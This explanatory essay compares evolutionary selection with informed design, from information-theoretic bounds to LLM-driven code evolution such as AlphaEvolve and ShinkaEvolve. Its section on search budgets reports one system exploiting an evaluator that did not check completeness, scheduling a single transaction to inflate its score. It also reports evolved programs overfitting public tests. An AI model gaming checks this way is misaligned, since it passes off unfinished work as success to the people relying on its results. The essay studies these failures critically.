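A related formula applies when a language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one that scores highest. Researchers measure how far the kept answers depart from the model's usual ones with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound, which in bits is:

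log₂ *n* − (*n* − 1) / (*n* ln 2)

For a thousand answers, the bound is about 8.5 bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares this formula with exact values and finds that the true divergence can be lower and level off as *n* grows. That makes sense if the model can produce only a few different answers, because more attempts will mostly repeat them.

The log₂ *n* limit assumes that the search uses only the identity of the winner. A simple loop of random edits meets that assumption. But testing a program also produces exact scores, error messages and a list of failed cases, and a proposer that can read these may get much more information from each round. The limit also covers only the information that selection adds to what the proposer already had.

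### Mutation and recombination

Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to biology in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and only two of the children reproduce, selection keeps one in eight, which is 3 bits of information. He put the figure for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, shared across the whole species, and calculated that selection could protect at most 25 megabytes of genetic information from copying errors. When he wrote a simulation to check this, the results didn't match, so he added a note telling readers not to rely on the calculation, though he still thought that species gain information slowly. Robert Worden had derived an even lower limit in 1995, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation, as he recalls in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022).

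The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer for species that reproduce sexually. His model, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, treats a genome as a string of *G* bits, each good or bad, and defines fitness as the number of good bits. With mutation alone, fitness can rise by about one bit per generation. With recombination, in which each child gets a random mixture of its parents' genes, it can rise by about √*G* bits per generation, or about 10,000 for a genome of 100 million bits.

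Recombination helps because it creates variation without making genomes worse on average, whereas most random mutations to a good genome do harm. Shuffling the genes of two parents leaves the average number of good bits the same, but some children get many more than others, and selection keeps those. This is consistent with the log₂ *n* limit, which applies to picking a single winner. Choosing which 500 of 1,000 candidates survive has about 2⁹⁹⁵ possible outcomes, and recombination can combine the gains from many survivors.

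MacKay's model also implies that recombination lets selection maintain a much larger genome. If each bit has probability *m* of being copied incorrectly, the largest genome that selection can maintain is of order 1/*m* with mutation alone and 1/*m*² with recombination. When Wei Dai, another LessWrong member, rewrote Yudkowsky's simulation, the amount of information that selection could maintain also seemed to grow with 1/*m*².

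This assumes that the bits contribute to fitness independently. Watkins, in *Precision of adaptation*, agrees that sexual evolution has a much higher capacity to take in information, but adds that using this capacity requires genetic codes that spread the information out. The settings in a training recipe might come close to MacKay's assumption, if each one helps regardless of the others. Computer programs usually don't, because one half of a program relies on things defined in the other half. Neural networks trained separately have a similar problem, since the weight in a given position may have a different function in each network.

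### Searching without a gradient

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights by following the gradient, a list of how quickly the error changes as each weight changes. Calculating the whole list takes about as much computation as running the network a few times.

Suppose a search without the gradient tries moving all *d* weights in a random direction. We can describe that direction with *d* numbers whose squares add up to 1, one of which measures how closely it lines up with the gradient. Because the direction is random, each square averages 1/*d*. If the error curves equally in every direction, the most a move along a line can reduce the error is proportional to the square of the line's alignment with the gradient, so a random line achieves, on average, 1/*d* of the improvement available along the gradient. With a billion weights, the search would need about a billion times as many steps.

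That penalty is a worst case of sorts, because it assumes that every direction matters equally. If the error depends mainly on a few thousand combinations of weights, the penalty may be closer to a few thousand. Blind search also has no penalty relative to following a gradient when no gradient exists, which is true of most of what developers change outside the weights, such as a program's code or the choice between two tools.

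*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) reports that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch, and attributes this to the space of possible programs being both enormous and discrete. The number of candidates often grows exponentially with the number of elements that can mutate. Size alone can't explain the failure, since there are also exponentially many phrases and a blind search can find the right one in 2,860 tries. Discreteness seems more important, because changing one symbol in a program often breaks it, so the score gives little guidance about which programs are nearly right. The paper suggests that very advanced AI might one day make it possible to evolve software by writing a more intelligent scoring function.

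### What selection can learn from a score

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave a precise definition of what selection can find, which the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) sets out. The goal is to evolve a rule that gives the right answer, +1 or −1, in every situation. A randomised procedure produces variants of the current rule, and selection compares them only by their performance:

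performance = average over situations *x* of *r*(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

Here *r* is the candidate rule and *f* is the ideal one. Performance is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for one that does no better than a coin toss. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if some mutation procedure can get as close to perfect as we like using numbers of variants and generations that grow with the problem size *n* like *n*² or *n*³, say, and not like 2ⁿ.

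In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that the evolvable classes are exactly those a learner can learn using only correlational statistical queries. In each query, the learner proposes a function and finds out roughly how well it correlates with the right answers, without seeing individual examples. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states that every such learner has an evolutionary algorithm that does the same job, and that every evolvable class has such a learner. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to ideal rules that change over time.

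Some simple rules fall outside these classes. Suppose a lamp lights when an odd number of the switches in a secret subset of 100 are on. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets. Over all settings of the switches, a guess that is wrong about even one switch predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time. The score therefore doesn't show whether a wrong guess is close, as in the phrase puzzle when only the whole phrase counts. More sophisticated queries barely help, because any one function can correlate noticeably with only a few of the possible rules. Yet someone who records the lamp's state for slightly more than 100 random settings can find the subset by solving simultaneous equations.

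This is a very clear case for Yudkowsky's side. At a billion guesses a second, selection by average score would take far longer than the age of the universe, while a person who understood the structure could finish in an afternoon. But the result depends on hiding the individual examples from the search. An AI search that ranks candidates only by their average benchmark score meets this condition, but one that looks at which cases each candidate fails does not.

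Feldman's theorem also favours selection by allowing the mutation procedure to be any efficient randomised algorithm, and his proof constructs one to suit the class of rules. So a class can be evolvable even if random edits to a program would never find the right rule.

### Chaitin's comparison of search and design

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2010) compares random evolution with design in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity*. He models an organism as a program that prints a whole number, and larger numbers count as fitter. A mutation can be any algorithm that turns one program into another, and a mutation that takes *n* bits to write down has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Chaitin estimates how many mutations it takes to reach roughly the largest number that any program of *N* bits can print.

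| Method | Mutations needed | For *N* = 100, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, starting afresh each time | about 2ᴺ | 10³⁰ |
| Random mutations, keeping improvements | about *N*² | 10,000 |
| The best mutations, in the right order | about *N* | 100 |

The proof uses a number called Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. A program that contains the first *N* binary digits of Ω can print a number of about the required size. Mutation *k* adds 1/2ᵏ to an organism's current estimate of Ω. If the new estimate is still too low, the organism prints a larger number and survives. If it is too high, the organism runs forever and selection rejects it. A designer applies mutations 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gets one more digit right each time. When mutations are random, mutation *k* turns up about once in every *k* tries, or slightly less often, so waiting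 for each in turn takes roughly 1 + 2 + ... + *N* tries, which grows as *N*². Chaitin had proved only that random evolution is at least this fast, not that it must be slower than design.

The usual objection is that Chaitin's evaluator is impossible to build. It must determine whether each mutated program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Chaitin openly assumes an "oracle" that supplies the answer. He thinks this is fine for judging organisms but questionable for weeding out mutations that never finish. Martin-Delgado (2011), in *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution*, notes that the problem is computable for any fixed size of program. That is true, but the computation would quickly become far too large to carry out.

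A later version avoids the oracle by limiting how long programs can run. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) reports that this version needs on the order of *n*²(log *n*)² mutations to reach *n* bits of complexity, so the speed of cumulative evolution doesn't depend on an impossible evaluator. Real AI searches also use time limits. But the result leaves out the computing time needed to test each mutation, and testing often uses most of the compute in AI.

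Chaitin's result also depends heavily on which mutations are likely. Martin-Delgado points out that flipping every bit in a program is about as probable as flipping a single bit, because both mutations have short descriptions. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) notes that the same process would take exponential time if all mutations were equally likely. In earlier work, Chaitin allowed only changes to one or more adjacent bits and could not show that improvements would accumulate. His later mutations are still blind, but they include large, orderly changes that random edits to code would almost never produce. An AI search would therefore need a much better way of proposing changes than random edits to come close to his assumptions.

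## The view that a trained model can supply the variation

A language model can easily write the large, orderly changes that random edits don't produce, because it has learned from a lot of code that people wrote and kept. This suggests a middle view, in which the loop of variation and selection stays but a language model proposes the changes. The search then no longer depends on a working program turning up by chance.

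### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Stanley and colleagues, 2022) proposed using a language model trained on code to make the mutations in an evolutionary search. A year later, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used the idea to make mathematical discoveries by evolving a single Python function of up to about 20 lines. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. It also found better rules for packing objects into as few bins as possible. The search took millions of samples from small language models, and its developers reported success in only 4 of 140 runs. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this reporting with the common habit of publishing only the best run.

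FunSearch looked for programs that build a mathematical object instead of looking for the object directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why that can help. Suppose someone wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. An ordinary search adds and removes single links until no small change helps, and it can easily get stuck at a mediocre network. A search over short programs is less likely to get stuck there, because the best networks often have a regular structure that a short program can describe, while many mediocre ones may have no short description.

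AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change hundreds of lines in any programming language, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that then runs by itself:

1. A database stores earlier programs with their scores.
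2. The system picks one program from it as the parent and a few others as inspiration.
3. The system puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, the text that the language model receives. The prompt also contains instructions, and the user can add equations, advice or whole research papers.
4. The language model writes edits to the parent. Each edit gives a piece of the existing code and its replacement.
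5. The system applies the edits to make a new program.
6. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
7. If the program looks promising, the system adds it to the database and returns to step 2.

The database has to balance high scores against variety. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two techniques for this. An island model divides the programs into groups that evolve mostly separately, so that one early success doesn't take over the search. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each kind, so a long program competes mainly with other long programs.

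AlphaEvolve originally used two of Google's Gemini models for step 4, a fast one for most ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ideas. The evaluator can start with easy tests and drop the programs that fail them, which leaves more computing time for the rest. Novikov and colleagues say the search needs few enough samples to allow about 100 hours of computing for each candidate.

### What AlphaEvolve found in mathematics

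Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, most of which involve finding an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. For example, it found an arrangement in 11 dimensions of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one without overlapping. The previous record was 592.

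AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two matrices, each a four-by-four grid of numbers. The method uses 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The textbook method takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found its method by improving a program that searches for such methods. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports 15 mutations in that process.

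Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, then ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most and beat it on several. In one case, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved that it works, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. They found that AlphaEvolve worked best when the score rose smoothly towards a good solution, and sometimes did poorly otherwise. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports improved bounds for Ramsey numbers and the travelling salesman problem. Google has also used the system on its own chips, data centres and AI training.

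In most of these runs, the evolving program searched for the object instead of constructing it directly. It had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find a better object than the best one so far. One slow request to a language model could therefore produce a program that tested millions of candidates. The programs that did well early tended to search broadly, and later ones made fine adjustments.

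### How blind the variation still is

An example from Novikov and colleagues shows how far this is from random mutation. The prompt contains a program that trains a neural network to classify images with 86.2% accuracy, an earlier program that reached 79.6%, and a request for a new idea based on expert knowledge of machine learning. The model's answer expands the network from three blocks to six and adds a technique called weight decay, with the explanation that this should stop the network from fitting its training images too closely. The model probably wrote this change partly because similar changes have helped similar programs, so the change is not blind in the biologists' sense.

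The direction comes partly from code that people kept because it worked. This is an effect of past selection, like the linked limbs in Watson's example, so Kronfeldner would not count it as coupling. But the prompt also describes the current task and includes the current scores, so the model can write changes that suit what the evaluator rewards now. That counts as coupling, but it is far from complete, because many of the changes make the program worse.

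*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) gives some idea of how much a prompt can steer the variation. The researchers asked language models for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between customers. When one customer's signal becomes too weak for the promised speed, it is best to release most of that customer's share to the others. A rule for releasing capacity appeared in 13 of 20 programs when the prompt stated the facts about the network confidently, but in only 3 of 20 when it hedged the same facts. The models thus supplied the idea of releasing capacity, but no wording produced a program that did so at the right signal strength. Evolutionary search then found one that did.

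Variation can also be blind at one level and informed at another. When AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for an object, the program may well search by making random changes, even though a language model chose that method with some foresight.

More foresight doesn't always make a better search. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less for input and 30 times less for output. On one fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to beat the published record, but it still cost less, at a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. But runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that included some cheap ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker models added variety, which can help if the evaluator removes the bad ideas.

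### Baselines that don't select parents

If a language model's proposals are already good, choosing good parents for them may matter less. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. They compared it with two much simpler methods:

- Independent sampling asks the model for a program from scratch, many times over, and keeps the best.
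- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran successfully, and shows them to the model with their scores before asking for 20 more. After ten rounds it starts again.

Neither independent sampling nor sequential sampling favours high-scoring programs as parents. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 of language-model use on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with prompts that contained little expert advice. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling on six.

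Two of the problems in each count were ties, so ShinkaEvolve did strictly better than independent sampling on five problems and strictly better than sequential sampling on three. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may have decided some of the close results. Sequential sampling also involves some selection, because it discards programs that crash, and a model shown three programs with their scores can imitate the best one. The experiment still tests whether choosing parents for their scores helps, and it found no clear benefit on these problems.

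How people set up the problem made a much bigger difference. One of the nine problems is to find a function that makes a certain number as small as possible, and earlier researchers had built the function from four standard polynomials. With that set-up, AlphaEvolve and all three methods lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rescaled the polynomials to reduce numerical errors and allowed eight of them. All three methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement more than ten times as large.

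Advice in the prompt mattered too. When packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published score in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without them. The same hints made both baselines slightly worse, perhaps because they were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. A difference in score between two search methods can therefore come from their prompts.

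Reports differ on how much work the set-up takes. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours per problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding hidden constraints and working out which scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Open problems in mathematics often have a precise definition of success, which may explain part of the difference.

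Gideoni and colleagues got similar results on ten hard optimisation problems. Each method wrote 50 programs per problem, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a specialised system, on six, but independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran at the first attempt, so Gideoni and colleagues had to let both baselines debug them. Feedback from earlier attempts was clearly useful in the competitions, even without a careful choice of parents.

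### How noisy scores choose poor agents

Selection can also do harm when the scores are unreliable. Gideoni and colleagues used three search methods, including ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling, to design agents for questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each design was a program that could call a small language model up to ten times before answering. The searches scored designs on the 30 questions from 2024, usually asking each question three times, and the researchers then tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

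Every winning design lost more than 10 points of accuracy. A simple hand-written design, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5 points and beat all of them. The winners also scored lower when Gideoni and colleagues retested them ten times each on the 2024 questions, because the searches had partly selected for luck.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes about 60 evaluations of every question to measure a design's accuracy with a standard deviation of half a point. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluations, so with three evaluations it would be:

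0.5 × √(60 / 3) ≈ 2.2 points

If a search scores 50 equally good designs, the highest score will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations too high, which is about 5 points here. The winning designs' extra loss was close to that. Trying more designs would increase this overestimate unless the scoring also improved.

The proposed remedy is to give every design a quick test and then test the most promising ones, such as the top 20%, more thoroughly. With this change and a more robust way of comparing designs, independent sampling found an agent about as good as one that takes the most common of ten answers. That is a modest result for an automated search, since a person could write the second agent by hand in a few minutes.

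### Evolution with 64 proposals

Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari found a clearer benefit from evolution in the second part of their study of mobile networks. (O-RAN, in the title, is a set of open standards for such networks.) Four customers had guaranteed speeds, but the network never had enough capacity for all four at once, and their signals faded at different times. A program with slightly outdated information had to decide whom to serve.

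Each method ran ten times, with 64 proposals per run from a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For prompting alone, the model proposed 64 separate programs; for evolution, it proposed 16 and then four changes in each of 12 rounds, each time working from a parent picked from the four best programs so far. The evolution prompts included the parent's code and score, along with details such as how often customers missed their guaranteed speed. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari tested the winners on 200 simulated signal patterns not used in the search. On their scale, a simple fixed rule scores 0% and a program that always has the current signal scores 100%.

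| Method | Gain on unseen signal patterns |
|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 16.3% |
| Evolution from scratch | 32.1% |
| Evolution starting from the simple rule | 51.0% |
| An expert's hand-written rule, without search | 58.9% |
| Evolution starting from the expert's rule | 64.9% |

Prompting alone gained little after the first few programs, while evolution was still improving when the budget ran out. Results varied widely between runs, and the gap between the first two rows is only about twice its standard error. The larger problem is that prompting alone included no earlier programs or scores, so the results don't show how much of evolution's advantage came from feedback and how much from selecting parents. This baseline resembles independent sampling, the weaker of Gideoni and colleagues' two baselines.

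A starting program with a lower score sometimes ended up ahead. In the scores used for selection, a 40-line program rose from 0.204 to 0.564 on average, while a 134-line program started at 0.297 but reached only 0.394. The two programs differed in several ways, so length may not be the reason, but a long program full of special cases could be harder to improve.

Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari also read some of the evolved programs that scored below the expert's rule. One program overestimated fivefold how much data a good signal could carry. They corrected this by changing one number from 11.8 to 2.19, which raised the program's score from 0.32 to 0.73, higher than the average result of any of their searches. They tested the repair on the same signal patterns that the search had used, so the gain might be smaller on other patterns.

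An earlier and simpler version of the task had two customers. Models wrote 144 programs, each in a single attempt, and none beat the best fixed division of capacity, but evolution found one that did. That program ran unchanged on real radio equipment, where it gave one customer 44.5% more speed while the other's signal was too weak to use.

### Keeping only the best program

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, kept selection but removed nearly everything else, including any database or mechanism to encourage variety. Their method asks a language model for 64 or 512 edits to one program. If the best edit scores at least as well as that program, the next round starts from the edited version. They compared this with repeated sampling, which edits the original program every time, and gave both methods the same number of model outputs.

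On the circle-packing problem, Hill Sampling clearly won. Its best total for the radii of 26 circles was 2.63598, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586, after less than five hours on eight chips. On a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed about overlapping functions, it also did best and beat AlphaEvolve's record. Beck and colleagues tried adding more machinery there, such as showing the model several good programs, choosing programs for variety, or evolving separate groups. None of it significantly improved the results. (Random changes to the language model's own weights were less useful than ordinary sampling.)

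On a third problem, about sets of whole numbers, the methods didn't differ clearly, and all stopped at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting program seems to have steered them toward weaker solutions, because it considered only numbers below 250, while the best known sets can include numbers in the millions. A separate run reached 99% with another model, a hint about these larger numbers and no starting program. Beck and colleagues ran each method only three times per problem, so small differences between methods mean little.

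Hill Sampling works well on at least two problems even though it rejects every harmful change, a rule that would have blocked some of the routes to EQU in Avida. This may be because a language model can rewrite a whole section in one edit, so the search never has to keep a half-finished version that scores badly.

Xing and colleagues ran a similar method with small open models, repeating each setting ten times. With an 8-billion-weight model and 512 outputs, the method averaged 0.9985 on circle packing, where 1 is the best published result. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve with islands, averaged 0.828 with the same prompt. But on two other geometric problems, several runs of the simpler method got stuck at low scores. Keeping only the best program can therefore be efficient on average but unreliable in a single run.

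### How the winner changes with the budget

Xing and colleagues also measured how much better evolution does than independent attempts with the same number of outputs. With 128 outputs, the 8-billion-weight model gained about 0.12 on circle packing and about 0.10 on a point-spacing problem. With 512 outputs, its gain on the point-spacing problem shrank to 0.016 because independent attempts had nearly caught up, while a larger model still gained 0.115. When a model was too weak for a task, extra rounds gave no gain distinguishable from noise.

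They suggest that these differences arise because each problem may have one family of algorithms that works well, which a model may propose often or rarely. If the model rarely proposes it, many separate attempts help find it. Once the search has found it, more rounds of refinement help.

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five problems, with 200 steps per run. On a problem about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX ranked last by average single run but first by best of 40 runs. On another problem, with a tenth of the full budget, the best plan was four long runs for EvoX and 36 short ones for OpenEvolve. These results make it hard to trust any ranking based on one run per problem, including the ranking of ShinkaEvolve against its baselines.

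More runs also gave the systems more chances to find faults in the evaluator. One task was to order 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly, but the evaluator didn't check that all 100 were included. One system produced a program that scheduled only one transaction and scored more than four times as high as the best program from any other system. Two of that system's 40 runs found this fault, so a single run would probably have missed it.

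### Which edits bring the gains

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes during a search, which final scores don't show. Its dataset, EvoTrace, contains every program from 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on 16 problems. A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and people who checked 200 of the edits mostly agreed with it.

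The most common type of edit was tuning numerical settings, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Edits that made the program more efficient had about 1.6 times the odds of an improvement, and edits that changed its overall structure had slightly lower odds than that. Edits that added an outside code library had 3.6 times the odds, but this was the only type on which the people and the model did not agree well.

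Much of the search was wasted. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to ones deleted earlier in the same lineage. Each run had 100 steps, but the best program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting one.

Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numerical settings with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses earlier results to choose which values to try next. With 24 tries per program, the tuning matched or beat the search's best score for 13 of the 15 programs that they compared with the end of the run. On these mathematical problems, the language model seems to have been most useful early on, when it found a good structure, and an ordinary optimiser could have done much of the rest.

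They also tried to repeat 36 successful steps by giving a model exactly the same prompt ten times. The typical new program differed from the original and got 76% of its score. That figure doesn't quite support their conclusion that the improvements are broadly repeatable, because a program with 76% of the original's score could still be worse than the parent it was meant to improve.

Some of the gains did not carry over to held-out tests. Two of the four systems ended with programs that overfitted the public tests on at least 30% of the competitive programming problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's search gained about 1,600 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost about as many even though its score on the public tests had risen.

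### What would reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing methods that give the language model different information before it writes the next program. All of them keep the best program at the end.

| Method | Earlier programs shown to the model | Chosen for high scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling, and prompting alone in the O-RAN study | None | No |
| Repeated sampling (Beck and colleagues) | The starting program | No |
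| Sequential sampling | Three random ones, with scores | No |
| Hill Sampling | The best so far | Yes |
| Evolution in the O-RAN study | One of the best four, with its score | Yes |
| ShinkaEvolve | Several from an archive | Yes, balanced against variety |

The O-RAN study compares a method that shows the model no earlier program with one that shows it a good program, and finds a large difference. Gideoni and colleagues compare showing it random earlier programs with showing it carefully chosen ones, and find little difference. Both results can be true if most of the benefit comes from seeing earlier attempts. Hill Sampling's better result on circle packing suggests that choosing the best attempt can also help, but the method it was compared with showed the model only the starting program, so the result doesn't establish how much of the benefit comes from choosing.

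The size of the budget could explain much of the rest. Suppose a good program needs three features, and each attempt has a one-in-five chance of getting any given feature right. An independent attempt gets all three with probability (1/5)³, or 1 in 125, so the chance of at least one success is about 40% in 64 attempts and about 98% in 500. An evolutionary search that keeps each feature it finds needs only about 5 × 3 = 15 attempts. On the same problem, evolution would look far better than independent attempts with a budget of 64 but hardly any better with a budget of 500.

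This fits the studies fairly well. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari used 64 proposals from a small model. Gideoni and colleagues used stronger models and hundreds of programs for each mathematical problem, and each program could search for up to five minutes. Xing and colleagues found that evolution's advantage shrank on one problem when the budget was larger. The 50-program optimisation problems fit less well, because independent sampling won on eight of ten despite the small budget. Perhaps the model could already write a good program in one attempt, or ShinkaEvolve used its 50 attempts badly.

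A better test would keep the model, problem, prompt and number of outputs the same and change only which earlier programs the model sees. It could see none, random ones without scores, random ones with scores, or the best ones. Each version would need many runs at several budgets, with held-out tests for the winning programs. None of these studies does all of this. They also don't replace the language model with random edits on the same problems, which would show how much the model contributes to the results.

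## What random changes to programs and network weights have achieved

Programmers were evolving code long before language models could write it. Their searches show what random changes can achieve without any knowledge of what the code does. More recently, researchers have made random changes to neural network weights, and these have worked much better than the large number of weights would suggest.

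### Programs as trees

The best-known way to evolve code is genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza set out in a 1992 book of that name. Koza wrote each program as a tree. The formula *x* × (*x* + 1), for example, is a multiplication sign with two branches below it. One branch is *x*, and the other is a plus sign with its own two branches, *x* and 1. The user supplies test cases and a list of functions that programs may contain, and the search goes as follows:

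1. Build several hundred random trees.
2. Run each program on the test cases and score it. The score is its fitness.
3. Pick parents at random, with better odds for the fitter ones.
4. Make new programs from the parents. In crossover, two parents swap randomly chosen branches. In mutation, a new random branch replaces an old one.
5. Return to step 2 with the new programs.

In Koza's usual settings, crossover produced 90% of each generation, plain copying produced the rest, and mutation was not used. He chose functions that accept any value, so any branch could replace any other and every child program would run, though it would not necessarily be useful.

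In the 1990s Koza's group evolved electrical circuits, scoring each one in a simulator. One run produced a filter with the ladder-shaped layout that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917. Koza counted this as competitive with human work because the original had earned a patent. NASA engineers later evolved an antenna by varying small programs that specified where to bend and branch a wire. The antenna, which looks like a bent paper clip, went into orbit on three small satellites in 2006.

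Genetic programming has done much worse on long programs. Most random changes break working code, because if a program needs all of its parts, a new branch has to do everything the old one did before it can do anything better. Evolved programs also tend to grow without improving, which researchers call bloat. Crossover does no harm when it changes code inside a branch that is multiplied by zero. A program with a lot of this padding is more likely to have children as good as itself, so selection favours the padding. Koza capped his program trees at 17 levels to limit bloat. Genetic programming still works well for short formulas, and scientists use tools such as PySR to find equations that fit their data.

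### Evolving machine learning from nothing

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used random edits to search for machine learning algorithms. Each program had three parts, all empty at the start. One part set up the memory, one made a prediction, and one could change the memory after seeing the right answer. Mutations inserted, removed or altered instructions at random, using up to 65 operations of the kind people learn by the end of high school. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. In each cycle, the search picked ten programs at random, copied the best, usually mutated the copy, and discarded the oldest program in the population.

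Starting from empty programs, the search found a two-layer neural network that learns by gradient descent. The data for that experiment came from other small neural networks, which may have favored a network as the solution. The next experiment involved telling two kinds of object apart in tiny pictures. The best programs beat a simple network trained by gradient descent, and they used known techniques, such as averaging the weights over time. When the search started from an existing algorithm, it adapted that algorithm to the task. For example, when data were scarce, it added something like dropout, a standard trick of adding noise during training.

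All this took an enormous number of candidates. Real and colleagues estimate that good algorithms can be as rare as one in 10¹², even for a trivial task. Their tests were so small that one processor core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. A typical run used between 100 and 1,000 cores for five days, so it would go through roughly 90 billion to 4 trillion programs, counting repeats. A search of that size would be infeasible if each test required training a large model.

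### How much of Lion was hand-built

Several of the same researchers later got a practical result by starting from an existing program instead of an empty one. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues searched for an optimizer, the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the weights. They started from AdamW, the optimizer that most developers were already using. The mutations were random, but people had chosen the 45 mathematical functions that programs could use, and every program received the gradient as an input.

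Chen and colleagues also wrote a checker that rejected invalid programs before running them. In early experiments without it, there were so many invalid programs that the search made no progress. The checker also recognised programs equivalent to earlier ones, so only 20,000 to 30,000 of the 200,000 to 300,000 programs in a run needed testing. These programs became bloated too, and by the end of a run about 70% of the statements had no effect on the result. The researchers allowed these statements because a mutation could change only one statement at a time, and an unused statement might become a step towards a larger change.

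The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. The winning program was a strange piece of code. It found the sign of a number by dividing the number by the square root of its own square, and it calculated a hyperbolic cosine that the next step overwrote without using. The researchers simplified it and called it Lion. Apart from a standard term that shrinks the weights, the rule is:

change in each weight = −(learning rate) × sign(0.9 × momentum + 0.1 × gradient)

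Momentum is a running average of earlier gradients. Because the rule uses only the sign, every weight moves by the same amount, up or down.

Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to two percentage points, and Google used it in its search advertising system. But on some large language datasets it was not significantly better than AdamW. The search that found Lion scored programs on tasks that took 20 minutes or less on one chip, while the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. In many runs, programs reached a point where they kept improving on the small tasks but got worse on larger ones, so the researchers added a further round of selection on larger tasks. *Navigating LLM Valley*, a 2026 review of optimizers, calls for especially careful checks across model sizes for any optimizer developed through small tests.

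### When random search is enough

Random search draws every candidate independently and keeps the best. It is a useful comparison because it has no cumulative selection. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) used it to choose a network's layout. Researchers at the time were using elaborate systems for this, including ENAS, which trains one network to propose layouts for another. A version of random search that dropped poor candidates early did at least as well as ENAS on both standard benchmarks tested, one for text and one for images.

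Real and colleagues attribute results like this to how people had set up the problem. Designers of architecture searches usually allowed only sophisticated building blocks made by experts, so a large share of the possible layouts were good. Random search did much worse where people had built in less expert knowledge.

| Search | What people supplied | How random search did |
|---|---|---|
| Network layouts (Li and Talwalkar) | Expert-designed building blocks | At least as well as ENAS |
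| Optimizers (Chen and colleagues) | 45 functions and the gradient | The best of 2 million programs was far worse than AdamW |
| Whole algorithms (Real and colleagues) | Up to 65 simple operations | Good algorithms as rare as one in 10¹² |

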